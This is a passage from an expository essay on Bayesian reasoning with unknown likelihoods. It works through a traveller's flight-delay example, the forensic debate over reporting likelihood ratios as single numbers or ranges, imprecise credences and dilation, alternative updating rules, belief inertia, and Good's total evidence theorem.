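The traditional rule for cases like this is the principle of indifference, which tells people to spread their credence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to. Objective Bayesians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, want some such rule because they think a prior should be free from bias, while subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. But the principle doesn't single out one row of the table, because every row is even with respect to something. A weighting that is even in a is very uneven in the logarithm of a, and the traveller has no more reason to be indifferent about one than about the other.

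The same thing happens with a short list. If she divides faults into minor and serious and gives each a weight of one half, the probability of a posted delay is 0.65. If she divides serious faults into engine, hydraulic and landing-gear faults, and gives each of the four kinds a weight of one quarter, the probability is 0.775. Some objective Bayesians choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. But as Sprenger describes the method, they maximise entropy relative to a given division into hypotheses, so someone still has to choose that division. He also mentions that scientists may adopt an "impartial" prior by social convention, because no other would convince the people with an interest in the result. The need to convince them is a good reason for a research group to use a standard weighting, but it is hardly evidence that the weighting is right.

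It is more useful to bring in what the reasoner knows. One way is elicitation, which means questioning a person to find out her credences. *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2016) describes a method credited to the statistician Dennis Lindley. A person chooses between a lottery that pays 100 with a known probability and one that pays 100 if it rains tomorrow. The questioner adjusts the known probability until the person doesn't mind which lottery she gets, and that probability is her credence in rain. The traveller can do this for her weights, or for *a* itself with a ticket that is refundable if there is no fault. She can also check a weighting by what it implies. An even spread over *a* implies that half of all faults bring out a fire engine, which she may find absurd if she has flown a lot.

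Past cases also help, sometimes a lot. If she learns that a fire engine came out for seven of the last ten faults, the even weighting gives an average a of 0.67 and the logarithmic one (from one in a million) gives 0.64, so it hardly matters which she started with. But if a fire engine came out for none of the ten, the averages are 0.083 and 0.008, and her posterior is 0.68 with the even weighting and 0.17 with the logarithmic one. The choice of weighting then still determines whether the fire engine counts for or against a fault, because ten cases are far too few to estimate the probability of a rare event, though they are enough for a common one. She also has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases that she treats as similar. Fire engines may have come out at quite different rates for faults on this airline, on this type of aircraft and on all aircraft at this airport.

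The last step is to repeat the calculation with other reasonable weights, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. If the traveller's threshold for asking for another flight is a credence of 0.4, all three weightings in the table lead to the same decision. If her threshold is 0.6, the weightings lead to different decisions, and she should look for more information about a before relying on any of them.

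### One number or a range in court

Forensic scientists have to decide whether to report an average or a range. In several European countries, experts summarise a finding as a likelihood ratio, with the prosecution's account as H and the defence's as its rival. The judge or jury is supposed to supply the prior odds. Both sides in the dispute over averages and ranges accept that the ratio depends on assumptions, but they disagree about how the expert should deal with those assumptions.

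Take a bloodstain at a crime scene whose DNA profile matches the suspect's. If the suspect left the stain, a match is practically certain, so a is 1. If an unrelated person left it, the probability of a match depends on how common the profile is in the population, and nobody has tested the whole population. Taroni and colleagues describe the expert's uncertainty about this proportion by a beta distribution, a flexible family of weightings with two parameters, α and β. (Setting both to 1 spreads the weight evenly.) If a database contains n people, of whom s have the profile, the average is

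b = (α + s + 1) / (α + β + n + 1)

The extra 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the suspect, who also has the profile. In an invented example, the database has 1,000 people and none of them has the profile. Using the observed frequency would give b = 0 and an infinite likelihood ratio, repeating the best-fit mistake. With an even weighting, the formula gives b = 2/1003 and a ratio of about 500. A weighting that favours very rare profiles (α = 0.01, β = 1) gives a ratio of about 990.

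Taroni and colleagues argue that the expert should choose the parameters that represent her own knowledge and report the one ratio that follows. In their view, the proportion of people with the profile is a fact about the world, so she can be uncertain about it and estimate it. The probability of a match expresses that uncertainty and isn't a further fact to be uncertain about. Their *Rejoinder* (2016) to critics repeats this point. They argue that putting a probability on the probability would start an infinite regress, and that a court can't multiply prior odds by an interval. They consider it arbitrary to report only the interval's lower end, because that means choosing a value for the proportion that the expert herself thinks improbable.

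They do accept one use for a spread of ratios. Before a case, a laboratory can compare many pairs of samples, some from the same source and some from different sources, and count how often its method gives a ratio that supports the wrong conclusion. That count describes the method, and they think the court should still get one number for the case itself.

Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reply in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that this argument concerns a single person's beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, a juror multiplies her prior odds by her own likelihood ratio, and nothing in Bayesian decision theory requires her to use an expert's. Her ratio can differ from the expert's because she averages over the possible likelihoods using her own weights.

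This can matter a lot when a relative might have left the stain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the laboratory recovers only a partial profile, which one unrelated person in a thousand has but which the suspect's brother would have with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio then depends on how probable a juror thinks it is that the brother left the stain if the suspect is innocent. A juror who says zero gets a ratio of 1,000, one who says 1% gets about 670, and one who says 10% gets about 170. An expert who reports 1,000 has in effect assumed zero on the jurors' behalf.

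The choice of statistical model also matters. In one illustration, Lund and Iyer generated 10,000 pairs of artificial fingerprints, degraded one print in each pair, and used software to score the similarity between prints. They collected 10,000 scores for prints from the same finger and 100,000 for prints from different fingers. No score for different fingers was above 36, so the observed frequencies give an infinite likelihood ratio for a score of 37. But distributions that assign such a score a small positive probability also fit the data, and these give finite ratios. We can't tell from the data alone how rare such a score is for different fingers, just as we couldn't tell from ten past faults how rarely a fire engine comes out.

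Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to state a criterion for which models are plausible, fit many models that meet it, and report the range of ratios. They want this repeated under stronger and weaker assumptions, which they call a lattice of assumptions, so that a court can see how much the result depends on each. They don't think averaging over the models solves the problem, because another person could weight the models differently. Listing the assumptions isn't enough either, because a list doesn't show what other reasonable assumptions would have given. They expect the range to be narrow for good DNA samples from one or a few people.

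Eleven forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers answered them in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018). They called the argument a straw man, because nobody had proposed that jurors must adopt the expert's ratio. Jurors hear the expert explain and defend it, and can accept, reject or modify it. They agreed that sensitivity analysis is good practice, but said experts already do it. The criticism had been cited in an Australian case within 11 days of its publication, and they worried that if experts could use likelihood ratios only where they had plenty of data, some would go back to simply declaring a match.

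Other specialists are divided. Marjan Sjerps and other forensic statisticians, replying to Taroni and colleagues in *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), also supported likelihood ratios but viewed the uncertainty differently. In slides for a NIST panel, Sjerps suggested that a court could use an interval to decide whether to rely on a number or ask for more research. Taylor and Balding, in *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?*, argue against adding such a measure. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, a reply to a 2026 article, still hold that a lack of frequency data need not prevent an expert from giving a likelihood ratio.

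Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, as Lund and Iyer describe it, shows examiners how to derive a likelihood ratio from personal probabilities and allows them to translate it into words. Lund and Iyer point out that a juror can't multiply her prior odds by a phrase. In the United States, reports by the National Research Council in 2009 and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 2016 focused on measured error rates and discussed likelihood ratios only in passing. An unofficial University of Dundee guide, *5.14 Robustness*, describes a compromise in which examiners test how far the ratio moves under reasonable changes and give an interval when the data are too limited for a precise value.

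Taroni and colleagues seem right about what the expert should believe. If she has weights, her likelihood ratio is a single number, and putting an interval around it would count her uncertainty twice. But a juror wants to know whether his own weights would have led to a similar number, and he can't learn that from the expert's average. He could learn it from a table of the ratios that different weights produce. The regress argument doesn't apply to such a table, because it doesn't assign a probability to a probability.

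How much the range matters depends on the rest of the case. With the partial profile, a juror who started at odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach a credence of about 0.14 using the ratio of 170 and 0.5 using the ratio of 1,000. A juror who started at even odds would end up above 0.99 with either ratio.

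## Updating a range of credences

The traveller may have no good reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Her third option is to update her credence using each likelihood she can't rule out, and keep all the results. Philosophers and statisticians represent this state of mind as an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions. Each function represents one complete opinion, assigning a precise probability to every proposition under discussion. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) credits the philosopher James Joyce with comparing the set to a committee whose members have different degrees of confidence.

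Suppose she still thinks that p = 0.2 and b = 0.5 but has no idea about a. Her set then contains one function for every value of a from 0 to 1. All of them give a fault a probability of 0.2, so her credence in a fault is precise. Her credence that there is a fault and the board will show a delay is 0.2 times a, which ranges from 0 to 0.2. Her credence in a fault without a posted delay has the same range. The set contains more information than these ranges, because the two credences add up to 0.2 under every function, and this can't be inferred from the ranges alone.

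The usual way to update an imprecise credence is the generalized Bayes rule: apply Bayes' rule to each function separately and keep all the results. The new range for H runs from the smallest to the largest value, among the functions in the set, of

P(H and E) / P(E)

This assumes that every function gives E a probability above zero. If the board shows a delay, the traveller's credence in a fault changes from exactly 0.2 to a range between 0 (when a = 0) and 0.33 (when a = 1).

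She got the same numbers earlier by bounding her posterior, but they now mean something different. A person who calculates bounds may believe that one value between them is correct and that she hasn't found it yet. If her credence is imprecise, the whole set is her opinion, and she doesn't have a more exact degree of confidence. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can have such an opinion, but the rule works the same way in either case.

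### Dilation

If the board instead shows no delay, her posterior is 0.2(1 − a) / (0.2(1 − a) + 0.4), because a fault leads to this outcome with probability 1 − a. As a falls from 1 to 0, the posterior rises from 0 to 0.33. So she knows before she looks up that her credence in a fault will widen from 0.2 to the range 0 to 0.33, whatever the board shows. This widening is called dilation. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, trace its discovery to a 1974 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman investigated it in depth in 1993.

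Nothing like this can happen with a single probability function. Her prior is then an average of her two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome is, so if one posterior is above 0.2 the other must be below it. The functions in her set obey this individually:

| Value of a | Credence in a fault after a delay | Credence in a fault after no delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
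| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Dilation appears when we read each column as a range and ignore the rows. We get 0.33 in the middle column by assuming that a fault always leads to a posted delay, and 0.33 in the right-hand column by assuming that it never does. Gong and Meng point out that these assumptions can't both be true, so it would be a mistake to combine values from different rows.

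Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation requires the set to contain a function under which the hypothesis and the evidence are independent. In the traveller's case this is the function with a = b, shown in the row for a = 0.5. If she could narrow a to between 0.6 and 0.9, a delay would move her credence to between 0.23 and 0.31, and no delay would move it to between 0.05 and 0.17. Neither range contains 0.2, so she would learn something either way. Her credence dilates only if she doesn't know whether a delay counts for or against a fault.

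An example from Seidenfeld and Wasserman helps explain why evidence can widen a range of credences. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss, considered alone, has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads. *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) shows that once the first toss lands heads, the probability that the second does too may be anything from 0 to 1. The tosser might have a trick that makes the coin repeat itself, or one that makes it alternate. Either trick would make the first toss decisive evidence about the second, but an observer who doesn't know the trick can't tell which result the evidence supports.

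### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White uses another coin to argue that imprecise credences lead to absurd results. Let q be an obscure claim. The traveller has no idea whether q is true, but a friend knows. He paints over a fair coin so that she can't see which side is heads. He then writes "q" on one side and "not q" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "q" facing up.

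White reasons that her credence in heads was 1/2 before the toss, because the coin is fair. Seeing "q" shouldn't change that, because she doesn't know which side "q" is on. But she now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if q is true, so she must have the same credence in q as in heads, which is 1/2. The coin toss isn't evidence about q, so her credence in q should have been 1/2 from the start, rather than a range from 0 to 1.

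The generalized Bayes rule gives a different result. If a function in her set gives q a probability of r, then "q" faces up either because q is true and the coin landed heads, with probability r/2, or because q is false and the coin landed tails, with probability (1 − r)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads given that "q" faces up is r. Her set contains every value of r, so her credence in heads dilates from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not q" had faced up. The likelihoods are unknown here too. If H is that the coin landed heads, then a = r and b = 1 − r, so neither is known but they always add up to 1.

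Many people find it hard to accept that someone who knows a coin is fair should have no opinion about how it landed just because she has seen a label she can't interpret. The result also seems to violate the Reflection principle, which says that someone who knows what her credence will be after learning something should already have that credence.

Joyce replied that the traveller's state of belief will depend on which label she sees, even though her range for heads will be the same either way. Under a function with r = 0.9, the probability of heads is 0.9 if "q" faces up and 0.1 if "not q" does. The two sets of functions are mirror images, so both range from 0 to 1. She therefore doesn't know in advance which opinion she will have, and Reflection doesn't tell her to adopt either one now. Some philosophers still think that a defender of imprecise credences has to give up Reflection, because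 the traveller does know in advance what her range for heads will be.

White's second step is also weaker than it looks. Suppose q is the proposition that the traveller's bag is in a particular one of three identical lockers, so her credence in q is precisely 1/3. When "q" faces up, her credence in heads should fall to 1/3, although the coin is fair and she still can't tell which side is heads. Seeing the label should leave her credence in heads at 1/2 only if her credence in q was already 1/2. So when she has no idea about q, the puzzle doesn't show that she should keep her credence in heads at 1/2, unless we already accept that having no idea about q means giving it a credence of 1/2.

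### Rules that avoid dilation

The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have considered two ways of avoiding dilation: forbidding the sets of functions that produce it, and updating by a different rule. Forbidding the sets would require the traveller to claim knowledge she doesn't have. Her credence dilates whenever her range for a extends to both sides of b, so she would have to claim to know whether a delay counts for or against a fault.

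Gong and Meng compare the generalized Bayes rule with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. Under Dempster's rule, which Arthur Dempster introduced in 1967, the upper end of the new range is the largest probability of "H and E" in the set divided by the largest probability of E. For the traveller, this is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The lower end is 1 minus the same ratio for not-H, which is 1 − 0.4/0.6, or 0.33 again. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's. It uses the smallest probabilities instead of the largest, and the ratio for H is the lower end of the range, 0/0.4, or 0. The upper end is 1 minus the ratio for not-H, which is 1 − 0.4/0.4, or 0 again.

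| Rule | Credence in a fault after a delay | Credence in a fault after no delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Dempster's | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 |

Both alternatives give a single number, but one that is hard to believe. Dempster's rule here amounts to assuming that a = 1 if the board shows a delay and that a = 0 if it doesn't. This is the mistake of plugging in the version of H that best fits the evidence, whichever outcome occurs. The geometric rule amounts to choosing the worst-fitting version each time.

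Gong and Meng illustrate the rules with an old puzzle about three prisoners. One of them, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of B and C who will be executed, and the guard truthfully says B. Nobody knows how often the guard would name B rather than C if A were going to live. This is the traveller's problem with p = 1/3 instead of 0.2, because if A is going to die, the guard names B half the time. By Dempster's rule, A's chance of living rises to 1/2, as it would have if the guard had named C. By the geometric rule, it falls to 0 in either case. By the generalized Bayes rule, it lies between 0 and 1/2. That range is wide but enough for some decisions. If A could exchange fates with C, he should, because C's chance of living is between 1/2 and 1.

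A reasoner who follows either alternative can accept trades that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the traveller follows Dempster's rule. Before she looks at the board, her credence in a fault is 0.2, so she would sell for $25 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a fault. After she looks, her credence is 0.33 whatever she saw, so she would buy the ticket back for $30. She loses $5, to someone who needs to know nothing about the plane. If she follows the geometric rule, she would buy the ticket for $15 beforehand and sell it for $1 afterwards, losing $14. Statisticians call this a sure loss, and it is possible whenever the new range lies entirely above the old one, or entirely below it, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

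The generalized Bayes rule never produces a sure loss. Under any function in the set, the prior is an average of the possible posteriors, so the posteriors can't all be above it or all below it. The range as a whole therefore can't move entirely to one side. On the usual betting interpretation, the lower end of a range is the highest price at which a person would buy a bet, and the upper end is the lowest price at which she would sell it. A traveller who sold the ticket for $25 and then looked at the board wouldn't pay anything to buy it back, because the lower end of her range is now 0.

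Dilation can make her miss an opportunity, though, because she would have bought the ticket for $15 before looking but would turn it down afterwards. Gong and Meng think how bad this is depends on what the range represents. If it gives the prices at which she would bet, dilation only makes her stay out of some bets. But if it is an estimate of some true probability, they find it troubling that new information is certain to make the estimate less precise.

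Dempster's rule can be reasonable in other cases. Gong and Meng discuss an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which a boxer fights a wrestler and nobody has any idea beforehand who will win. After the fight and the toss of a fair coin, a witness reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster's rule makes the boxer's chance of having won exactly 1/2. The generalized Bayes rule leaves it anywhere from 0 to 1, and the coin's chance of having landed heads dilates to the same range.

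The better answer depends on how the witness knows that the results matched. If he saw both events, they may have matched because the boxer was certain to win and the coin happened to land heads, so the generalized Bayes rule seems right. If he knows that the toss decides the fight, the fight is as uncertain as the toss, and Dempster's answer seems right. Gong and Meng adopt Glenn Shafer's idea that updating requires a protocol, a description of what someone could have learned as well as what she did learn. The traveller knows her protocol, in which the board was going to show either a delay or no delay, and nobody guaranteed that the result would have any particular connection with a fault.

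Caprio and Seidenfeld study the opposite of dilation, which they call constriction, where the range for H narrows whatever the result. The generalized Bayes rule can't produce constriction in an experiment with finitely many possible outcomes, but other procedures can. Someone can pick a single function from her set, such as the one with the greatest entropy, though the added precision then comes from her choice rather than from evidence. A group can average its members' opinions repeatedly until they agree. A person can also forget a result on purpose. If the traveller could forget what the board showed, her range of 0 to 0.33 would shrink back to 0.2. Gong and Meng find guaranteed narrowing as unsettling as dilation. They ask why we shouldn't rule out some values at the start if a thought experiment would rule them out whatever its result.

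Hibshman and Weninger try to reduce dilation by adding layers of belief. In their model, a person has a set of probability functions, a set of weightings over those functions, a set of weightings over those weightings, and so on, and she updates every layer. They apply this to a fair coin and a second coin with an unknown bias. Before either toss, the probability that the coins will match is exactly 1/2, but once the fair coin lands heads, it may be anything from 0 to 1. The second layer still dilates to the full range from 0 to 1, but only one of its weightings gives a probability of 0 and only one gives a probability of 1, while infinitely many give each value in between.

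They conjecture that in the highest layers almost all the weightings settle on 1/2. They haven't proved this, but simulations support it. If the conjecture is true, the layers lead back to a single even weighting over the original functions. For the traveller, this would mean an average a of 0.5, so a posted delay would leave her credence at 0.2. That is a reasonable answer, but she could have reached it by averaging, and the even weighting is just as open to dispute here.

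### Many observations

One delay on a board isn't much evidence. Whether more evidence would narrow the range of credences depends on whether the unknown likelihood stays the same.

As before, Zoe tosses either Bob's fair coin or a coin from Alice, while Charlie watches. H is again the hypothesis that Zoe is using Alice's coin, with p = 0.2. Now suppose that Alice owns many coins, each with a chance of heads between 0.6 and 0.9. Zoe tosses her coin 20 times and gets 16 heads.

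If Zoe got one coin from Alice and used it throughout, its chance of heads is unknown but is the same number c each time. The likelihood ratio is then

c¹⁶ × (1 − c)⁴ / 0.5²⁰

This is 7.6 for c = 0.6, 47 for c = 0.8 and 19 for c = 0.9, so Charlie's posteriors are 0.65, 0.92 and 0.83, and his range is 0.65 to 0.92. The top of the range comes from an intermediate value, c = 0.8. Trying only the highest and lowest likelihoods is therefore not enough with several observations, although it was with one.

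Halpern and Pucella also describe a case in which Zoe decides at the start whether to use Alice's coins or Bob's. If she chooses Alice's, she asks Alice for a coin before each toss, and Alice may give her a different one each time, so c can change from toss to toss. The most favourable case for H is that Alice gave Zoe a 0.9 coin before each of the 16 heads and a 0.6 coin before each of the 4 tails. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8¹⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 5,000. The least favourable case is the reverse, with a ratio of 1.2¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.03. Charlie's range is now 0.007 to 0.999, so he has learned almost nothing from the same 20 tosses.

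The difference shows up even in Halpern and Pucella's original example, where Alice has only a double-headed coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four. Suppose Zoe tosses twice and gets heads, then tails. If she used the same coin both times, it can't have been the double-headed one, and Alice's other coin makes this result only 0.75 times as probable as Bob's coin does, so the tosses count against H. But if Alice gave her the double-headed coin first and the other one second, the result is just as probable as with Bob's coin, and the tosses count neither for nor against H. Halpern and Pucella think a constant likelihood is more appropriate in most cases, but suspect that it should be allowed to vary in some.

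Letting c vary freely is an extreme assumption, because the ends of the range depend on Alice having chosen her coins as if she knew how each toss would land. Assuming that c changes occasionally is often more realistic. If Zoe swaps coins once, after ten tosses, and each set of ten includes 8 heads, Charlie's range is still 0.65 to 0.92. If instead the first ten tosses all land heads and the next ten include 6 heads, his range is 0.08 to 0.99. So he now needs to know the order of the results, which made no difference when Zoe used one coin.

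More tosses sharpen the contrast. Suppose there are 100 tosses and 80 land heads. If Zoe used one coin throughout, Charlie's whole range is above 0.999. If the coin could change every time, the lower end of his range is below one in a hundred million and the upper end is practically 1. In this second case the extra tosses have widened his range, and they would also spread it towards 0 and 1 if Zoe were using Bob's fair coin and half the tosses landed heads. Each head multiplies the ratio between the most and least favourable likelihoods, so more tosses can't help Charlie unless he learns something about how Alice chooses her coins.

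The same question arises for any source of unknown reliability. If the man in the queue makes 20 remarks about the plane, the traveller needs to know whether he is equally reliable each time. If he is careful about only some subjects, she should at least group his remarks by subject before updating on them.

### Belief inertia

Suppose Charlie knows even less. Zoe uses one coin throughout, but if it is Alice's, its chance c of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After 16 heads in 20 tosses, the upper end of his range is still 0.92, since c = 0.8 fits best. But the lower end is 0, because Alice's coin might hardly ever land heads, which would make it far less likely than Bob's to produce this result. If all 20 tosses land heads, the upper end rises above 0.9999, but the lower end stays at 0, as it would even after a million heads.

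The upper end of Charlie's range can never fall below his prior of 0.2, because one of the possible coins has c = 0.5, and for that coin the likelihood ratio is always 1. His range will therefore include everything from 0 to 0.2 no matter how many times Zoe tosses the coin or how it lands, and this failure to narrow is called belief inertia.

A very wide prior has a similar effect even if the likelihoods are known. Gong and Meng prove that if a credence in H starts out as the full range from 0 to 1, the generalized Bayes rule leaves it there for any evidence whose lower probability isn't zero. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a prior of 0.01 to 0.91, but a prior of one in a million only to 0.001. However strong the evidence, the range contains a prior so low that it stays close to 0 after updating. The geometric rule fails in the same way. Dempster's rule can narrow the full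 range, as it did for the boxer, but it exposes the reasoner to a sure loss in other cases. Gong and Meng remark that avoiding sure loss and learning from complete ignorance both seem like basic requirements, yet none of the three rules satisfies both.

Hibshman and Weninger give the example of an urn containing 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. Intuitively, drawing a red ball first should make her more confident that the next will be red. But each function in her set specifies fixed proportions, so under each one the first draw doesn't change the probability that the next ball is red. Drawing a red ball eliminates the functions under which there are no red balls and leaves the rest of the set unchanged.

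Hibshman and Weninger report disagreement about belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley argues that it is what happens to someone who starts with totally imprecise beliefs, and not really a problem. He thinks that when people have hardly any information, no reasoning will reveal which hypothesis is most probable. "There are limits to the power of reason," he writes. Susanna Rinard argues that a completely imprecise set doesn't represent a possible state of mind, so nobody should start from one. Aron Vallinder thinks that belief inertia is a widespread problem for some interpretations of imprecise credences.

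Walley's reply is fair for a single observation but less convincing for the urn. A person who has drawn a thousand balls, 900 of them red, no longer lacks information about the colours. If her opinion about the next ball has not changed since the start, the set does not represent what she has learned.

The simplest fix is to leave out extreme values. If the prior in H ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the lower end to 0.91. But someone has to choose the lower end, and if she chooses 0.0001, the same evidence raises it to only 0.09. A person who says she has no idea has no obvious basis for choosing one cut-off over the other. The same difficulty arose with the lower limit of a logarithmic weighting.

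Another solution is to use a set of weightings over the values of c instead of a set of fixed chances. Each toss then shifts weight towards the values that fit the result. Suppose Charlie uses the beta distributions that forensic scientists use for DNA profiles, keeps α + β equal to 2, and lets α vary from 0.5 to 1.5. After 16 heads in 20 tosses, his credence in H ranges from about 0.47 to 0.77, rather than from 0 to 0.92. But to get this narrower range, he has to assume less ignorance about c at the start. If he lets α get as close to 0 as he likes, his set again includes weightings concentrated on coins that hardly ever land heads, and the lower end of his range for H returns to 0.

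Hibshman and Weninger's extra layers also deal with the urn, if their conjecture is true. In the highest layers, nearly all the weightings would start with a credence of 1/3 that the next ball is red. Drawing a red ball would raise this to about 0.51, and drawing a second would raise it to about 0.61. If the second ball were yellow instead, red and yellow would each get about 0.40. These numbers are sensible, but a single even weighting over the possible urns would give the same ones, so a person who wanted to avoid choosing a weighting ends up with one.

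### When vague likelihoods converge

An imprecise credence can avoid inertia if the reasoner knows enough about the likelihoods. Hawthorne showed that enough distinguishing evidence will very probably bring all the functions in a set to the same conclusion if they agree on which hypothesis each result favors. His proof, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with a single function. If a hypothesis is true and a rival makes different predictions, enough tests will very probably produce results that are far less likely under the rival. The clearest case is a rival that rules out some results. Suppose that in each of 19 independent tests, the true hypothesis gives a probability of at least 0.1 to results that are impossible under the rival. The chance that at least one such result occurs is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.86, and a single one refutes the rival. A second theorem covers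 rivals that make every result possible, where the evidence accumulates gradually.

The proof does not require likelihoods that everyone accepts, so it applies to each function in a set separately. The functions need to agree in direction only so that they do not lead to different winners.

The functions have to agree on whether a whole sequence of results supports H, not just on whether a single result does. If Alice's coin has a chance of heads between 0.6 and 0.9, a single head raises the probability of H on every function in Charlie's set and a single tail lowers it, but a series of tosses can raise it on some functions and lower it on others. Fourteen heads in 20 tosses is 3.4 times as probable with a 0.6 coin as with a fair one, but only 0.24 times as probable with a 0.9 coin, because a 0.9 coin would rarely land tails six times in 20.

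This can prevent convergence even if Zoe uses the same coin throughout. Suppose 65 of 100 tosses land heads, as expected from an Alice coin with c = 0.65. Charlie's credences in H then range from practically 0 to 0.96. The lowest comes from the function with c = 0.9, under which H implies that the coin lands heads nine times in ten. The tosses refute that chance of heads but not the claim that Zoe is using one of Alice's coins, and a function that fixes a single chance can't separate the two. If Charlie instead spread his weight evenly over values of c from 0.6 to 0.9, the tosses would shift it towards 0.65, and his credence in H would be about 0.89.

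If he could narrow c to between 0.7 and 0.8, he would not need to choose a weighting. The functions would then move in opposite directions only if between 60% and 66% of the tosses landed heads, which is unlikely in a long series whether the coin is of this kind or fair. Seventy heads in 100 tosses would move his range to between 0.98 and 0.999, and 50 heads would move the whole range below 0.0001.

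## Suspending judgment on the evidence and on the hypothesis

The traveller's remaining option is to ignore the delay and leave her credence in a fault at 0.2. She might call this suspending judgment, but people use that phrase for at least five different states of mind, which lead to different credences. As before, p = 0.2 and b = 0.5 unless the table gives another value.

| What the traveller does | Credence in a fault afterwards |
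| --- | --- |
| Discards the delay | 0.20 |
| Accepts the delay but leaves a open | 0 to 0.33 |
| Accepts the delay but leaves both a and b open | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Doubts whether the board showed a delay (a = 0.8, credence of 0.7 in a delay) | 0.23 |
| Uses a = 0.8 but has no settled prior (0.1 to 0.6) | 0.15 to 0.71 |

Discarding the delay gives the same number as judging it irrelevant, but it requires no claim about either likelihood. To judge the delay irrelevant, she would have to claim that a = b, and she would need some reason to think that faulty planes are delayed exactly as often as sound ones.

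Bayes' rule assumes that she is certain of what the board showed. If she saw it from a distance and is only 70% confident that it showed a delay, she can use a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. She takes the credence she would have in a fault if she were sure of the delay, and the credence she would have if she were sure there was none, and averages them. The weights are her new credences in a delay (q) and in no delay (1 − q):

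new P(H) = q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not-E)

With q = 0.7, this is 0.7 × 0.286 + 0.3 × 0.091, or about 0.23. The rule assumes that her glimpse of the board is relevant to whether there is a fault only because it is evidence about the delay. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey wrote that he was not a Bayesian if the word meant someone who updates by conditionalization.

Doubting the evidence can also change her credence in a fault. Before she looked, her credence in a delay was 0.56, so if the glimpse leaves her evenly divided about what the board showed, her credence in a fault falls slightly, to 0.19. If the 70% means that her eyes are right 70% of the time at that distance, whatever the board shows, she should combine it with her earlier 0.56, which gives a credence of 0.75 in a delay and 0.24 in a fault. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) represents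 uncertain evidence this way, by likelihood ratios. Whether the 70% is her new credence in a delay or the reliability of her eyes, she needs a and b, so doubting whether E happened doesn't solve the problem of an unknown likelihood.

The last row of the table describes someone who has no settled opinion about the hypothesis but knows exactly how strong the evidence is. The delay multiplies the odds on a fault by 1.6 under every function in her set, so both ends of her range rise. Conversely, if her prior in a fault had been 0.001, the delay could not have raised it above 0.002 whatever the value of a, so she could suspend judgment entirely on the value of a and still be confident that the plane was sound. A person can therefore suspend judgment on the strength of the evidence without suspending judgment on the hypothesis, and vice versa.

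This stops being true if she leaves both likelihoods open, because her posterior could then be anything from 0 to 1, even if she was 99.9% sure at first that there was no fault. People sometimes say that they have no idea what to make of a piece of evidence, so their opinion hasn't changed. That is consistent if they have discarded the evidence, or if their weights for a and b give both the same average. But a person who accepts the evidence and has no view about its strength in either direction has to give up her opinion about the hypothesis too.

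### When evidence may be ignored

Most Bayesians would say that the traveller isn't allowed to discard the delay. Under Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, people should use all their available evidence when they work out a probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a challenge that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Suppose a horse named Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that and many other facts. The view of probability that Ayer was attacking treats both figures as correct, each relative to its own evidence, but it doesn't explain why everybody would rather base a bet on the second.

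I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that a person who maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalization never expects to do worse by making a free observation before she chooses. Torsell reports that Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note that went unpublished for decades, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The traveller's case shows how the proof works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault would cost her $100 if she stays on her flight, and that switching to another flight costs $25 whether or not there is a fault. She should switch if her credence in a fault is above 0.25. If she doesn't look at the board, her credence is 0.2, so she stays and expects to lose $20. If she looks and a = 0.8, she sees a delay with probability 0.56 and switches, which costs $25. Otherwise she stays, with an expected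 loss of $9.09. Her expected loss if she looks is therefore 0.56 × 25 + 0.44 × 9.09, or $18, which is $2 less than if she doesn't.

Looking can't have negative value, because she could always look and then do what she would have done anyway. If switching cost $30, she would stay whatever the board showed, so looking would make no difference. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to people who update by Jeffrey's rule, so doubt about whether a delay occurred is not a good reason to ignore it either.

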